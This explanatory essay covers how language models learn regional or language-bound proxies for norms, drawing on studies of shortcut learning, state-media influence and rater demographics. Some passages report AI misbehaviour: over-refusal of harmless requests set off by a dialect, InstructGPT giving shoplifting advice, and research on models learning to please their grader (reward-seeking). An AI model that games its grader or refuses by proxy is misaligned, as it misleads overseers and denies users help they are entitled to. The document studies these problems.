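# Regional and cultural confounds in how language models learn norms

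## What it means to learn a regional cue instead of a principle

Large language models learn norms along with grammar and facts. A norm here is a rule or expectation about how to behave or judge, as shown in the model's answers: what it refuses, what it praises, and which side it takes when someone asks whether an act was wrong. Developers usually want the model to apply a general rule, called the intended principle, such as declining to help with serious harm. But the text and feedback that models learn from come unevenly from the world's regions, so a model can learn a norm that is tied to a language, a dialect or the name of a country.

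A cue is any feature of the input that the model can react to. It becomes a proxy when the model uses it in place of the intended principle because the two occurred together in training. Many proxies arise from a confound, a factor that varies with the factor of interest, so that nobody can separate their effects in the data. If most comments that raters marked as abusive are in one dialect, dialect and abuse are confounded, and a model trained on those comments may learn to treat the dialect itself as a sign of abuse.

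### How norms get into a model

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Nobody tells it what to approve of at this stage, but it predicts how an editorial in some language will continue better if it has learned what editorials in that language tend to conclude. It therefore picks up opinions along with grammar.

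Developers then fine-tune the model on prompts paired with the answers they want, including harmful requests paired with refusals. For preference feedback, people or another model then compare answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score any answer, usually using the Bradley-Terry formula, which converts wins in such comparisons into scores. During reinforcement learning, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. For tasks with checkable answers, such as arithmetic, a program can assign the reward directly.

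A model can pick up a regional cue at several stages of training. Its training text in a given language may lean towards the politics of the country where most writers of that language live. The example refusals it learns from may all be in English. The people who choose between its answers may find a dialect rude.

### Why the data may not settle which rule the model learns

Suppose every fine-tuning example is in English, some of them harmful requests with refusals and the rest ordinary requests with helpful answers. Both "decline harmful requests" and "decline harmful requests phrased in English" fit this set. The two rules produce the same output on every example, so they get the same training score, and more English data won't distinguish them. A harmful request in Swahili would, because only the first rule requires declining it. Adding a hundred Swahili refusals to the set would rule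 out the English-only rule, but "decline harmful requests in English or Swahili" would still fit.

This is an old philosophical puzzle about induction, and machine learning has run into it often. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups many of the cases under the name "shortcut learning". In its simplest example, a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures of the same sort. When the researchers broke the link between shape and position, it fell to random guessing, because it had learned where the shapes were and not what they looked like. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the training set, since the moons were smaller. The same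 problem occurs with photographs, where networks that had mostly seen cows on grassland failed to recognise a cow on a beach.

Two points from that work apply directly here. A test drawn from the same source as the training data can't expose a shortcut, so perfect refusals on new English requests don't show whether the model will refuse in Swahili. More data alone doesn't fix the problem, because a very large dataset can contain the same systematic associations as a small one.

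When the data fit both the narrow rule and the general one, which rule the model learns depends on its inductive bias, the sum of the assumptions built into its design and training. A convolutional network could not have taken the position shortcut, because it handles a shape in much the same way wherever it appears in the picture. Something similar may help a model trained only on English examples. If it represents harm in roughly the same way in every language, those examples could teach it the general rule through cross-lingual transfer, the carrying over of behaviour from one language to another. Underdetermined data therefore make it possible for a model to learn the narrow rule, but whether it does is an empirical question.

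Researchers later described the same failure in systems that pursue goals. The standard illustration, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) retells, is a video game agent that earns a reward if and only if it collects a coin. During training the coin was always at the end of the level, and the agent learned to go there, even though the reward was correct throughout. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines the phenomenon by two conditions: in the new setting, the system can still do what its designers intended, but its behaviour fits some other goal. The paper also notes that the learned goal may come to depend, without anyone noticing, on features that stay fixed throughout training. The language of the safety examples could easily be such a feature.

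One of their experiments shows that a few counterexamples may not be enough to teach the intended rule. An agent on a grid collected apples for reward while monsters chased it, and it could pick up shields for protection. In training episodes of 25 steps, monsters were almost always around. The agent did eat some apples and was never rewarded for picking up a shield, so its training contained the information needed to find the intended rule. Yet in episodes of 200 steps, it kept gathering shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. Its behavior fell somewhere between the intended rule and the fully mistaken one. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included many stretches without monsters, behaved as intended. By analogy, training a model on a few refusals in other languages might lead it to refuse in those languages only some of the time.

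It also matters whether the feedback was right. In the coin game it was, but the agent still learned the wrong goal. In other cases the feedback rewards the wrong thing, and a system that learns it faithfully has a misspecified goal. The two are hard to tell apart from outside. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that it had trained mostly on innocent questions, where "give an informative answer" and "give an informative answer if the question is harmless" lead to the same behavior. But they add that OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first, so the raters might have preferred the harmful answer. The same ambiguity arises with regional norms. A model that treats a dialect harshly may have generalized from a coincidence in its training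 examples, or it may have learned what its raters taught it. More varied examples would help in the first case but do little in the second.

### How a cue spreads when nobody rewards it

None of this shows how strong the association between cue and principle has to be. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) ran a controlled test of this in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*. They gave a small open model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, four-option multiple-choice arithmetic problems, each with a hint that another person had suggested one of the options. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The hint was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time in separate training runs, and a control run had no hints.

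The test for reliance on the hint used 512 fixed questions, each shown to the model with two different wrong hints. A model was relying on the hint if it chose a particular wrong answer more often when the hint named that answer than when it named another. In the runs where hints were right at least half the time, models ended up following almost every wrong hint. In the 10%, 25% and no-hint runs, the effect stayed near zero. With four options, a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than a blind guess, so models came to rely on the hint only when it was more accurate than guessing. Even a hint that was wrong half the time was enough, probably because such a small model did worse when it tried the arithmetic itself.

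Soubki and colleagues explain the result with an equation that George Price devised for evolutionary biology. Give every pair of prompt and answer a score $s$ for some trait, such as agreeing with the hint. Let $\omega$ be the factor by which one training update multiplies that answer's probability. For a trait that one can read off the text, the change in its average level $T$ is

$$\Delta T = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega, s).$$

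A trait becomes more common if it tends to appear in the answers that training makes more likely, whatever the reason those answers are favored. Estimates from this formula came within 0.033 of the measured change in hint-following. The formula accounts for changes rather than forecasting them, because the covariance has to be measured again at each step. The experiment studied hints rather than languages, but the same mechanism applies to any trait. If the clearest and best-informed answers in a training run happened to assume American law, that assumption would spread even though no rater had asked for it.

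More varied training is the obvious remedy, and Shah and colleagues found that it did prevent the failure in the coin game. But a strategy that carries over from one training environment to the next can gain from all of them, whether or not it is the intended one. "Harmful and in English" carries over poorly, because it stops earning reward once the language changes. The intended principle carries over well, but so may reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader wants and supplying it. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. In its toy model, reward-seeking wins once training is diverse enough, and the rarer it is at the start, the more diversity it needs. For norms, the worry would be that a model drops its crude English-based proxy and instead guesses what a rater in each region would like to hear. Such arguments have so far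 been mostly qualitative. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, so that researchers can test these arguments.

Evidence on reward-seeking is mixed. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues found that versions of OpenAI's o3 from later in a training run sided more with their grader than earlier versions did (*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, 2026). vigji tried to replicate the result on the open model Olmo 3 but did not find the effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, 2026). Neither result bears directly on training diversity, so the hypothesis about it still rests mainly on the toy model.

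### A worked example with 1,000 comments

A cue can change a decision even when the model reasons without a mistake, as in a simple filter for abusive comments. Suppose raters have labelled 1,000 comments as abusive or not, 200 in a dialect and 800 in the standard variety. They labelled 80 of the dialect comments abusive, a base rate of 40%, and 120 of the standard ones, a base rate of 15%.

Now a new comment arrives. Its content is twice as likely to turn up in an abusive comment as in a harmless one, and this holds in both varieties. Bayes' rule says to multiply the starting odds by two:

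- In dialect, the odds start at 80 to 120. Doubled, they are 160 to 120, a probability of 57%.
- In the standard variety, the odds start at 120 to 680. Doubled, they are 240 to 680, a probability of 26%.

A filter that blocks anything above 50% blocks the comment in dialect but allows it in the standard variety. If the model could not tell the varieties apart, it would have started from a ratio of 200 to 800 and arrived at 33% for both versions, and the filter would have allowed both.

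Geirhos and colleagues describe a similar case in medicine. A network that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays had learned to recognise which hospital system a scan came from, for instance by a metal token visible in the image, and combined this with the pneumonia rate there. Its predictions were reasonably good until scans came in from new hospitals. The network identified the hospital from the image itself, and a model can likewise identify dialect from the words of a comment, so deleting a column marked "dialect" from the comment data would accomplish little.

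Whether the filter is wrong depends partly on the labels. Suppose the raters misread harmless dialect and only 30 of the 200 comments were really abusive. The true base rate would then be 15%, as in the standard variety, the right estimate would be 26% for both, and the model would have learned the raters' error. If the labels are accurate, 57% is the best available estimate, and someone who only wants to minimise mistakes should accept it. Someone who thinks the intended principle was to judge a comment by what it says would still object. About 43 of every 100 dialect comments like this one that the filter blocks are harmless, and they are blocked because of what other people wrote in the same dialect. More data won't settle this disagreement, because it is about which principle the developers meant.

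### Measuring the cue gap

The test that all this calls for is a matched pair: two inputs with the same content that differ in one cue only. For refusals, the cue gap is

$$P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{content}, \text{cue A}) - P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{content}, \text{cue B}).$$

These are probabilities because a model can answer the same prompt differently from one attempt to the next. With 100 attempts on each side and refusal rates near one half, the difference has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so detecting a small gap takes many pairs or many attempts. Averaging across topics can also hide gaps. If a model refuses 20 points more often in one language on half of the topics and 20 points less often on the other half, its average gap is zero.

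The comment filter's two estimates differ by 31 points, yet it always blocks the dialect version and never the standard one. The cue changes the decision only when the content is borderline. The filter blocks a dialect comment if its content is at least 1.5 times as likely in abusive comments as in non-abusive ones, but in the standard variety the ratio must be about 5.7. Below the lower threshold both versions pass, and above the higher one the filter blocks both. A test made up of flagrant abuse and obvious pleasantries would therefore find no gap in the filter's decisions.

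Matching prompts is hard because translation alters tone, length and connotation along with language. Swapping one country's name for another keeps the rest of the wording the same but can change the facts, as with a question about buying a gun in Switzerland or in Japan. Work on reward-seeking offers a useful precaution. Højmark and colleagues tested whether a model follows its grader, but teaching it that "the grader likes this coding style" could shift its behaviour for other reasons. The model might infer that users like the style too, or might use the style more just because it had recently been trained on text about it. So they trained two copies on opposite stories, with the preferences of the grader and a rival authority swapped, and measured the difference between the copies. A study of regional cues can likewise reverse the roles of cue and content and check which of them the refusals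 follow.

The part of a gap that the intended principle doesn't call for is an error. Some principles make place relevant. Whether a landlord may evict a tenant at two weeks' notice depends on the jurisdiction, so a model that gave the same answer for every country would be wrong nearly everywhere. Similarly, someone writing a polite letter in German has to choose between *du* and *Sie*, a choice that doesn't arise in English. A gap of zero can therefore also be a failure, for instance if the model applies one country's tenancy law to everybody.

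A user's language also doesn't reliably indicate where they live. Spanish is an official language in some twenty countries with different laws, and many Arabic speakers rent flats in Berlin. The applicable law is relevant to the answer, but a model that infers it from the language of the question is still relying on a proxy. It would be better to ask where the user lives.

### What a gap can mean

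Cue gaps take different forms, and a single matched pair is rarely enough to tell which one is present. Identifying the form requires matched pairs on several topics, some with harmful content and some with harmless content.

1. *A norm that fails to carry over.* The model declines harmful requests in English and complies with the same requests in another language. On harmless requests it behaves alike in both. The all-English training set could produce this.
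2. *A norm set off by an irrelevant cue.* The model declines a harmless request because it is in a certain dialect or mentions a certain country. Declining harmless requests is over-refusal, and here the cue brings it on. The comment filter belongs here.
3. *A different norm for each language.* The model applies a settled standard within each language, but the standards differ. It might be strict about blasphemy and relaxed about alcohol in one, and the other way round in the next. The gap changes sign with the topic.

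The remedies also differ. More refusal training in the weaker language might repair a norm that failed to carry over, but it could worsen the problem in a model that already over-reacts to that language.

Before attributing any of these patterns to a proxy, we have to consider more mundane explanations, the first of which is weak ability. In a low-resource language, one with little training text, the model may not understand the request well enough to recognize the harm in it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) separates incompetent behaviour in a new setting from competent pursuit of the wrong goal, and warns that improvements that fix the first can worsen the second. A model that gets better at Zulu without extending its norms to Zulu will give more useful help with harmful requests. By Shah and colleagues' rough test, a system has a capability if light tuning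 or a well-chosen prompt quickly brings it out. If the model can explain in English what a Zulu request asks for and why it is dangerous, lack of understanding is a poor explanation for why it complied.

Bad translation can produce the same numbers even if the model is not at fault. Researchers often translate their test questions from English by machine, and a dangerous request may come out vague, harmless or meaningless, so someone who reads the language has to check the translations. A gap may also be deliberate policy rather than something the model picked up by accident. A company may restrict election questions in one country to comply with its law, or run a separate filter that covers only some languages. Published rules or testing the model without the product around it can reveal this. The remaining possibility is legitimate adaptation, as with tenancy law. It is the hardest to rule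 out by experiment, because researchers must first say what the principle requires in each place.

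## How the text a model reads ties political judgments to a language

During pretraining, a model can learn to use a text's language to predict what comes next. For example, when a Chinese sentence begins with the name of China's legislature, many of the continuations in the training data come from mainland China, where the Communist Party's Publicity Department scripts some of the news and censors remove criticism. When the sentence is in English, more of the continuations come from foreign journalists and academics. A model that predicts well in both languages will therefore continue the sentence differently in each.

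Some arithmetic makes the mechanism clearer. Let $w_{k\mid\ell}$ be the share of text about a government in language $\ell$ that comes from source $k$, and let $p_k$ be the fraction of that source's text that is favourable. A model that merely reproduced its training text would answer favourably with probability

$$P(\text{favourable}\mid \ell)=\sum_k w_{k\mid\ell}\,p_k .$$

Suppose state outlets praise the government in 90% of passages and independent writers do so in 40%, whichever language they write in. If state outlets supply 60% of the text in one language and 5% in another, the model will be favourable 70% of the time in the first and 42.5% in the second. The gap appears even though independent writers praise the government equally often in both languages. Censorship in the first language would widen the gap by deleting critical passages, which would raise the share of independent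 passages that praise the government above 40%.

### How unevenly text is spread over languages

English makes up a larger share of language models' training data than of the web. In *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, Takase and Honda (2026) identified the language of 100,000 pages from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that supplies much of the text in training sets. Developers rarely publish the language mix of their own data, so Takase and Honda estimated it by having each open model generate 100,000 passages from an empty prompt and counting how many were in each language.

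| Language | Common Crawl (%) | Llama 3.1 (%) | Qwen 3 (%) | Gemma 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 43.0 | 92.3 | 73.4 | 74.9 |
| Russian | 9.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| German | 6.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| French | 5.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| Spanish | 5.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 6.2 |
| Japanese | 4.2 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Chinese | 4.1 | 2.6 | 22.8 | 3.1 |

Meta did publish the language mix for Llama 2, and the method put those languages in roughly the right order, with rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.80 for two sizes of the model. Rank correlations measure only the order, not the shares, so the small percentages are rough. Counting websites instead of pages gives a similar picture. W3Techs (2026) found English on 49.7% of sites whose language it could identify, Spanish on 6.1% and German on 6.0%.

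Because most languages have so little text, who wrote it matters a good deal. General skills seem to transfer between languages more easily than local knowledge. When Takase and Honda compared models with different amounts of Japanese training, scores on maths and general questions in Japanese rose with the logarithm of total training compute, while scores on questions about Japanese culture rose with the compute spent on Japanese text. Both trends are rough, since the models came from different developers. But if knowledge of a country's politics is learned in the same way as knowledge of its culture, a model will get much of it from whoever publishes in that country's language.

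### State-scripted news in the training data

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) provides the most detailed evidence that this affects political judgments. It reports six linked studies, five of them about China. Those five start from two collections of articles that the researchers call state-coordinated: 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier work had traced to government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought.

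The first study looked for this wording in CulturaX, an open training corpus built from Common Crawl with about 189 million documents in Chinese. The researchers scored the similarity of documents' five-word sequences from 0 (no sequences in common) to 1 (the same sequences in the same proportions) and counted a score of 0.2 or higher as a match. Two research assistants checked pairs just above that cutoff; one judged that 86% of them involved copying, and the other judged that 95% did.

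About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese portion, matched the official wording. A similar search for text from Chinese Wikipedia matched only a twelfth as many. The official wording was concentrated in documents about politics, where it could most affect political judgments. Between 3.28% and 23.98% of documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions matched, depending on the keyword, while documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who excluded those sites would still keep most of the official wording.

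OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so the second study tested their models for memorization. Waight and colleagues picked the 1,000 twenty-word phrases most characteristic of the state-coordinated articles, and about as many characteristic of other Chinese web text. They gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and compared its continuation with the real ending. They counted a phrase as memorized if turning the continuation into the real ending took edits amounting to less than 40% of the length of the longer of the two. Five models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, had memorized between 3% and almost 10% of the state-coordinated phrases, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary phrases. Lowering the threshold to 20% roughly halved the rate.

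Perhaps official phrases are just easy to guess. To check, the researchers collected the endings that followed each ten-word opening in a sample of CulturaX and computed their entropy,

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of cases with ending $i$. Entropy is zero if only one ending ever occurs. The median was 0.836 for the state-coordinated phrases and 0.002 for the others, so the official phrases were harder to guess, and the models had probably seen them in training. Neither study measures an effect on what models say about China, though. A model could also have picked up a slogan from any page that repeated it.

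### What the added text does to a small model

The third study changed the training text itself. Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13B, an open model with very little Chinese in its training data, and continued its pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents:

- news articles scripted by the government;
- unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length;
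- ordinary web documents from CulturaX, matched by length only, after removing those that resembled state-coordinated text.

The researchers trained each version on 64,000 documents and saved a copy after every 6,400. They then fine-tuned every copy on the same 6,706 instructions, almost all in English, so that it could answer questions. The comparison model got this fine-tuning but no extra Chinese text. Every copy and the comparison model answered 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system, and GPT-4o judged whether the copy's answer or the comparison model's was more favourable to China. A score of 50% would mean no difference between the two.

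After training on only 6,400 scripted news articles, the new model gave the answer more favourable to China almost 80% of the time. Unscripted news and web text also made answers more favourable, but by less. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the comparison model and the one trained on web text answered yes. The model trained on unscripted news answered no and described a hybrid system, while the one trained on scripted news described China as a democracy. The 80% figure measures how often answers became more favourable, not by how much, but scripted news also produced the largest increase when GPT-4o rated each answer by itself. The main findings also held for the newer Llama 3.1 8B.

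The change was largely specific to the language and the topic. Answers about other countries moved much less. Training on scripted news, which is in simplified Chinese, most affected answers in that script, followed by traditional Chinese, Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean. Each of these shares fewer tokens with simplified Chinese than the one before it. English answers about China also became somewhat more favourable, so the difference between Chinese and English answers understates the total influence of the added text. A company could close this gap by translating every prompt into English, but the effect on the English answers would remain.

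This study provides causal evidence because the researchers chose the text, held the later tuning constant and measured what changed. But it probably exaggerates the effect the same articles would have in ordinary pretraining. The model read them last, and later examples tend to have more influence. In a commercial model, they would be mixed in with trillions of other tokens.

### The same questions in Chinese and English

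If state-coordinated text has shaped commercial models in this way, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. The fourth study tested this in a preregistered experiment in which GPT-3.5 answered 70 questions about China and 191 about other subjects in both languages. The researchers translated the answers so that both answers to each question were in the same language, and nine assistants chose the more favourable one without knowing which language each was originally written in. For questions about China, they chose the answer originally written in Chinese 75.3% of the time.

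For the other questions the figure was 52.8%, close to chance. But that average hides some variation, because on some questions most assistants preferred the Chinese answer and on others most preferred the English one. A larger test, with 828 questions about six countries and a language model as judge, showed part of the reason. Several models were also kinder to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, while English-speaking countries showed no clear pattern. On questions about China, the judge found the Chinese answer more favourable in these shares of comparisons:

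| Model | Chinese answer more favourable to China (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 68.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6 |
| GPT-4o | 84.0 |

These results fit a political judgment tied to a language better than they fit weak Chinese or poor translation. If weak Chinese caused the gap, more capable models should have a smaller one, but within each company's pair the more capable model had the larger gap. If a clumsy translation of a word such as "autocracy" caused it, the translation should also distort answers to the same question about Britain or the United States. The difference is also hard to call legitimate adaptation, because whether a legislature is a rubber stamp does not depend on the language of the question.

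The researchers changed the language of the question and the answer changed, so the comparison shows that language affects the answer. They did not change how the commercial models were trained, so it remains an inference that state media caused the gap. The comparison also does not show which answer is closer to the truth, since English text about China has its own slants.

The fifth study repeated the comparison with real questions that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. It used 822 from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. Every commercial model tested was again more favourable in Chinese. In a sample of political WildChat queries, half asked ChatGPT to write something, such as a school essay, and 30% sought information or an opinion. The slant could therefore end up in what users write as well as what they read.

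### Thirty-seven countries

In their sixth study, Waight and colleagues looked for the same pattern elsewhere. They chose 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language, so that one government's media rules would cover most of the text in that language. Four models answered 4,941 prompts, about 134 per country, in both English and the country's national language. The researchers compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index, an annual ranking by Reporters Without Borders.

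The less free a country's press, the more the models' answers in its own language favoured its government compared with their answers in English. In the countries with the freest media, the Claude models showed almost no difference between the languages, and the GPT models were somewhat less favourable in the national language. The pattern held for five other measures of media freedom, and when Spanish replaced English as the comparison language. When Chinese replaced English, it held for three of the four models. The pattern was weaker for questions about named leaders, especially with Claude, probably because Claude avoids judging political figures.

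This study is correlational, and press freedom varies with many other factors. The six countries in the freest group are all Nordic or Baltic, while the ten in the two least free groups, from Vietnam to Türkiye, lie wholly or mostly in Asia. Region and media control are therefore confounded at both ends of the scale, as are wealth and the amount of text available for training, to some extent. Questions about the United States generally did not show the same pattern, so the results can't be explained by some languages simply producing warmer answers about governments. They could still be explained by something specific to a country's own language, such as national pride. A comparison within Asia would help separate the effects of region and media control, since the sample includes Japan, Nepal and Israel, which have freer media than those ten countries.

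The models in these studies date from 2023 and 2024, but the researchers report that the memorization, matched-pair and cross-country results also held for the newest models available when the paper came out.

### Could tuning or real opinion explain the gap?

Developers can change a model's political answers after pretraining, sometimes on purpose. xAI acknowledged that a change to its chatbot Grok's software had steered the chatbot towards a particular political topic. DeepSeek-R1, from a company under Chinese regulation, gave answers more favourable to China than GPT-4o's on 99% of prompts. Something similar could explain the gap between languages.

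The pretraining experiment shows that the slant can arise without such steering, because every version of Llama 2 received the same tuning and only the added text differed. It doesn't rule out a role for tuning in GPT or Claude. But two American companies seem unlikely to have deliberately made their models kinder to the Chinese government in Chinese, and to other governments in those countries' languages. Any effect of tuning is more plausibly accidental. If a company does most of its tuning in English, answers in other languages may stay closer to the pretraining text and keep its slant. When Waight and colleagues translated the fine-tuning instructions into Chinese, the added text had less effect, which is some evidence for this explanation.

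Real differences of opinion are harder to rule out. People who write in Chinese may think better of China's government than people who write in English do, and the models may have learned this accurately. The experiment's best evidence that this isn't the full explanation comes from comparing scripted and unscripted news. Both came from Chinese newspapers in the same years and covered broadly similar topics, but the scripted articles had a larger effect on the model. Government scripting therefore has an effect beyond that of the language and the general outlook of the press.

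But ordinary web text moved the model in the same direction. This may partly reflect sincere opinion, but it may also reflect official wording that the search missed, or censorship, which shapes what remains online without leaving phrases that a search could find. The web sample was also not matched by topic, so it may have moved the model less only because it contained less politics. A better test would use political writing by Chinese speakers beyond the censors' reach, in Taiwan or overseas, on the same topics as the scripted news. Those writers may still hold different opinions from people on the mainland, as well as being freer to express them.

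### Beyond politics

Waight and colleagues expect this kind of influence to be strongest when an institution publishes a great deal, repeats its key phrases and writes in a language that has little training text and few speakers elsewhere. Government propaganda often fits that description. For most other norms, no central office decides what people write. Chinese speakers, for example, write about caring for elderly parents or turning down an invitation without an official script. A model might still learn different judgments on such matters in different languages from the habits of many separate writers, but these experiments did not test that. They measured how favourable answers were, so they don't show whether a model's willingness to answer changes with the language.

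For the paper's one test outside politics, the researchers asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus at how many months of age a child should receive a given vaccine dose, using the main language of each of 59 countries. Every model gave the American age most often. Even where the local schedule differed, the models gave the American age between 50.8% and 68.8% of the time. The language made some difference. Among countries with their own schedules, GPT-4o gave the local age in an estimated 8% of cases when 60% of the language's speakers lived in the country, and in 16.8% when 98% did.

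So the larger effect was the opposite of the political one, because the models mostly applied one country's rule in every language. However, the questions never named a country, and the instructions allowed only a number as an answer. A model that gave the local age would therefore have been inferring the child's country from the language.

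## Whose preferences and principles the model is trained on

After pretraining, developers use preference feedback, written principles or both to decide which of the norms a model has learned will show in its answers. If most of the people who give that feedback or write those principles come from a few countries, the model can end up with those countries' norms even where most of its users would choose differently.

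### How a reward model combines two regions

Let $r$ be the reward model's score for an answer. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer X to answer Y depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(X \text{ preferred to } Y)=\sigma\big(r(X)-r(Y)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a gap of +1.39 gives 80%. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities fit the raters' choices as well as possible. If a share $p$ of raters prefers X, the best-fitting gap is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.

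Suppose a user writes that they are grieving, and the model offers a secular answer X and a religious answer Y. Region A supplies 70% of the raters, who prefer X with probability 0.8. Region B supplies the other 30%, who prefer X with probability 0.2. If nothing in the data reveals where a rater lives, the reward model fits the pooled rate:

$$0.7\times0.8+0.3\times0.2=0.62,\qquad \ln\frac{0.62}{0.38}\approx+0.49.$$

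Region B's raters alone would have produced a gap of −1.39. The pooled score represents a mild preference for the secular answer, which is typical of neither region. Region B's raters weaken the majority's preference but can't reverse it unless they make up more than half of the pool.

Reinforcement learning then exaggerates the result. Developers usually penalize the model for moving away from its starting point, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under that penalty multiplies the starting odds of X over Y by $e^{(r(X)-r(Y))/\beta}$. With $\beta=0.1$, a common setting, and even starting odds, a 62% majority among raters can in principle become odds of about 134 to 1, which means the model gives the majority's answer 99% of the time. Real training may stop short of this optimum.

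### When the prompt's language reveals the region

A reward model takes the prompt as well as the answer as input, and raters often write their own prompts. If region A's raters write in one language and region B's in another, the model can learn a gap of +1.39 for the first language and −1.39 for the second. Training favours this because it fits the raters' choices better than a single pooled gap. The prompt's language then acts as a proxy for the rater's region, although nobody labelled the regions. Reward models can also have the flaw of reacting to surface features of an answer, such as its dialect, but the language effect comes from fitting the raters' real preferences accurately.

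For condolences, many people would accept a separate norm for each language, but it would still serve some users badly. If 10% of the raters who write in region B's language share region A's preferences, the gap for that language is −1.05, and after reinforcement learning nearly everyone who writes in it gets the religious answer. If X were instead a refusal to help with serious harm, the intended principle would require the same answer in both languages, so a separate norm for each would be an error.

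When all the feedback is in one language, nothing in the data fixes the scores in other languages. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) found that every reward model it tested scored cultural content inconsistently across languages. Better reward models were more consistent, so weak ability probably explains some of the inconsistency. The paper hypothesizes that consistency follows the mix of languages in pretraining. A reward model built on Qwen 3 was most consistent with Chinese prompts, while two built on Llama and Gemma tended to be more consistent with English ones. The paper describes Qwen as trained mainly on Chinese, but Takase and Honda estimated that most of Qwen 3's training text was English. A weaker version of the hypothesis could still be right, since they also estimated that Chinese made up a much larger share of the training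 text for Qwen 3 than for the Llama and Gemma models.

Developers can also separate communities' preferences on purpose. In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026) weighted the preferences of different cultural groups during training. Across seven countries, this improved the reward model for the minority group by up to 7 points over their baseline.

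### Who has given the feedback

In real datasets, many countries supply far fewer than 30% of the raters. Anthropic released an early and widely used set of 169,352 comparisons, all in English. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that the set came from 115 people, 28 of whom made most of the comparisons. The released data don't show who made which choice, so nobody can check them for regional differences.

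In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues tried to collect preferences from a wider range of people. They asked 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk with 21 language models about subjects of their own choosing. Each person rated up to four answers to an opening message on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers recruited larger samples, roughly matched to the census, in Britain and the United States, and ran 33 smaller studies in other countries.

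The result is still heavily skewed. All the participants spoke English, and they were disproportionately white, Western and educated. Over 40% came from Britain and the United States, as Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) point out in *PLURAL*. India and Japan had nine participants each, Brazil and Malaysia one each, and Zimbabwe none. If nine of the 1,500 raters in the earlier example came from region B and the rest from region A, region B's disagreement would lower the reward gap from 1.39 to 1.36.

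Even so, PRISM shows that the choice of raters matters. When Kirk and colleagues ranked the 21 models by participants' ratings, one small Llama model ranked seven places lower among participants from Asia than overall, and a Mistral model ranked seven places higher among those from Africa. Some of this may be noise, because random groups of 100 people also disagreed a good deal about the top ten. Topic is another possible explanation, because American participants asked about abortion more often than those from any other region, and a model that handled abortion badly would have ranked lower among them. The researchers balanced the types of conversation but let people choose their topics, so region and topic are partly confounded.

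They also simulated what happens when a small group picks one model for everyone. In the American sample, letting 100 white participants choose tended to produce higher average satisfaction across the whole population than letting 100 representative participants choose, but it left non-white participants worse off. No model was likely to be the favourite of more than 45% of the American participants.

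### Why more varied raters are not enough

Raters can only choose among the answers they are shown. If all four candidate answers to a grieving user are secular, a rater who wants a religious one cannot express that preference, and the reward model learns nothing about it.

Zhang and colleagues measured how serious this problem is. They used two dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, a questionnaire on moral and social attitudes given to population samples in many countries. One dimension runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, such as economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as individual autonomy.

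The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for story ideas, in a language of their country. For each prompt, they chose among four answers. Two leaned towards opposite ends of a value dimension, one was balanced, and one was the default answer of Llama 3.3 70B.

In every country, people's choices were spread widely over both dimensions. Twenty-one leading models then answered the same prompts in English. Almost all of them had average scores on the secular-rational and self-expression side, and only 41% of people scored within the range the models covered.

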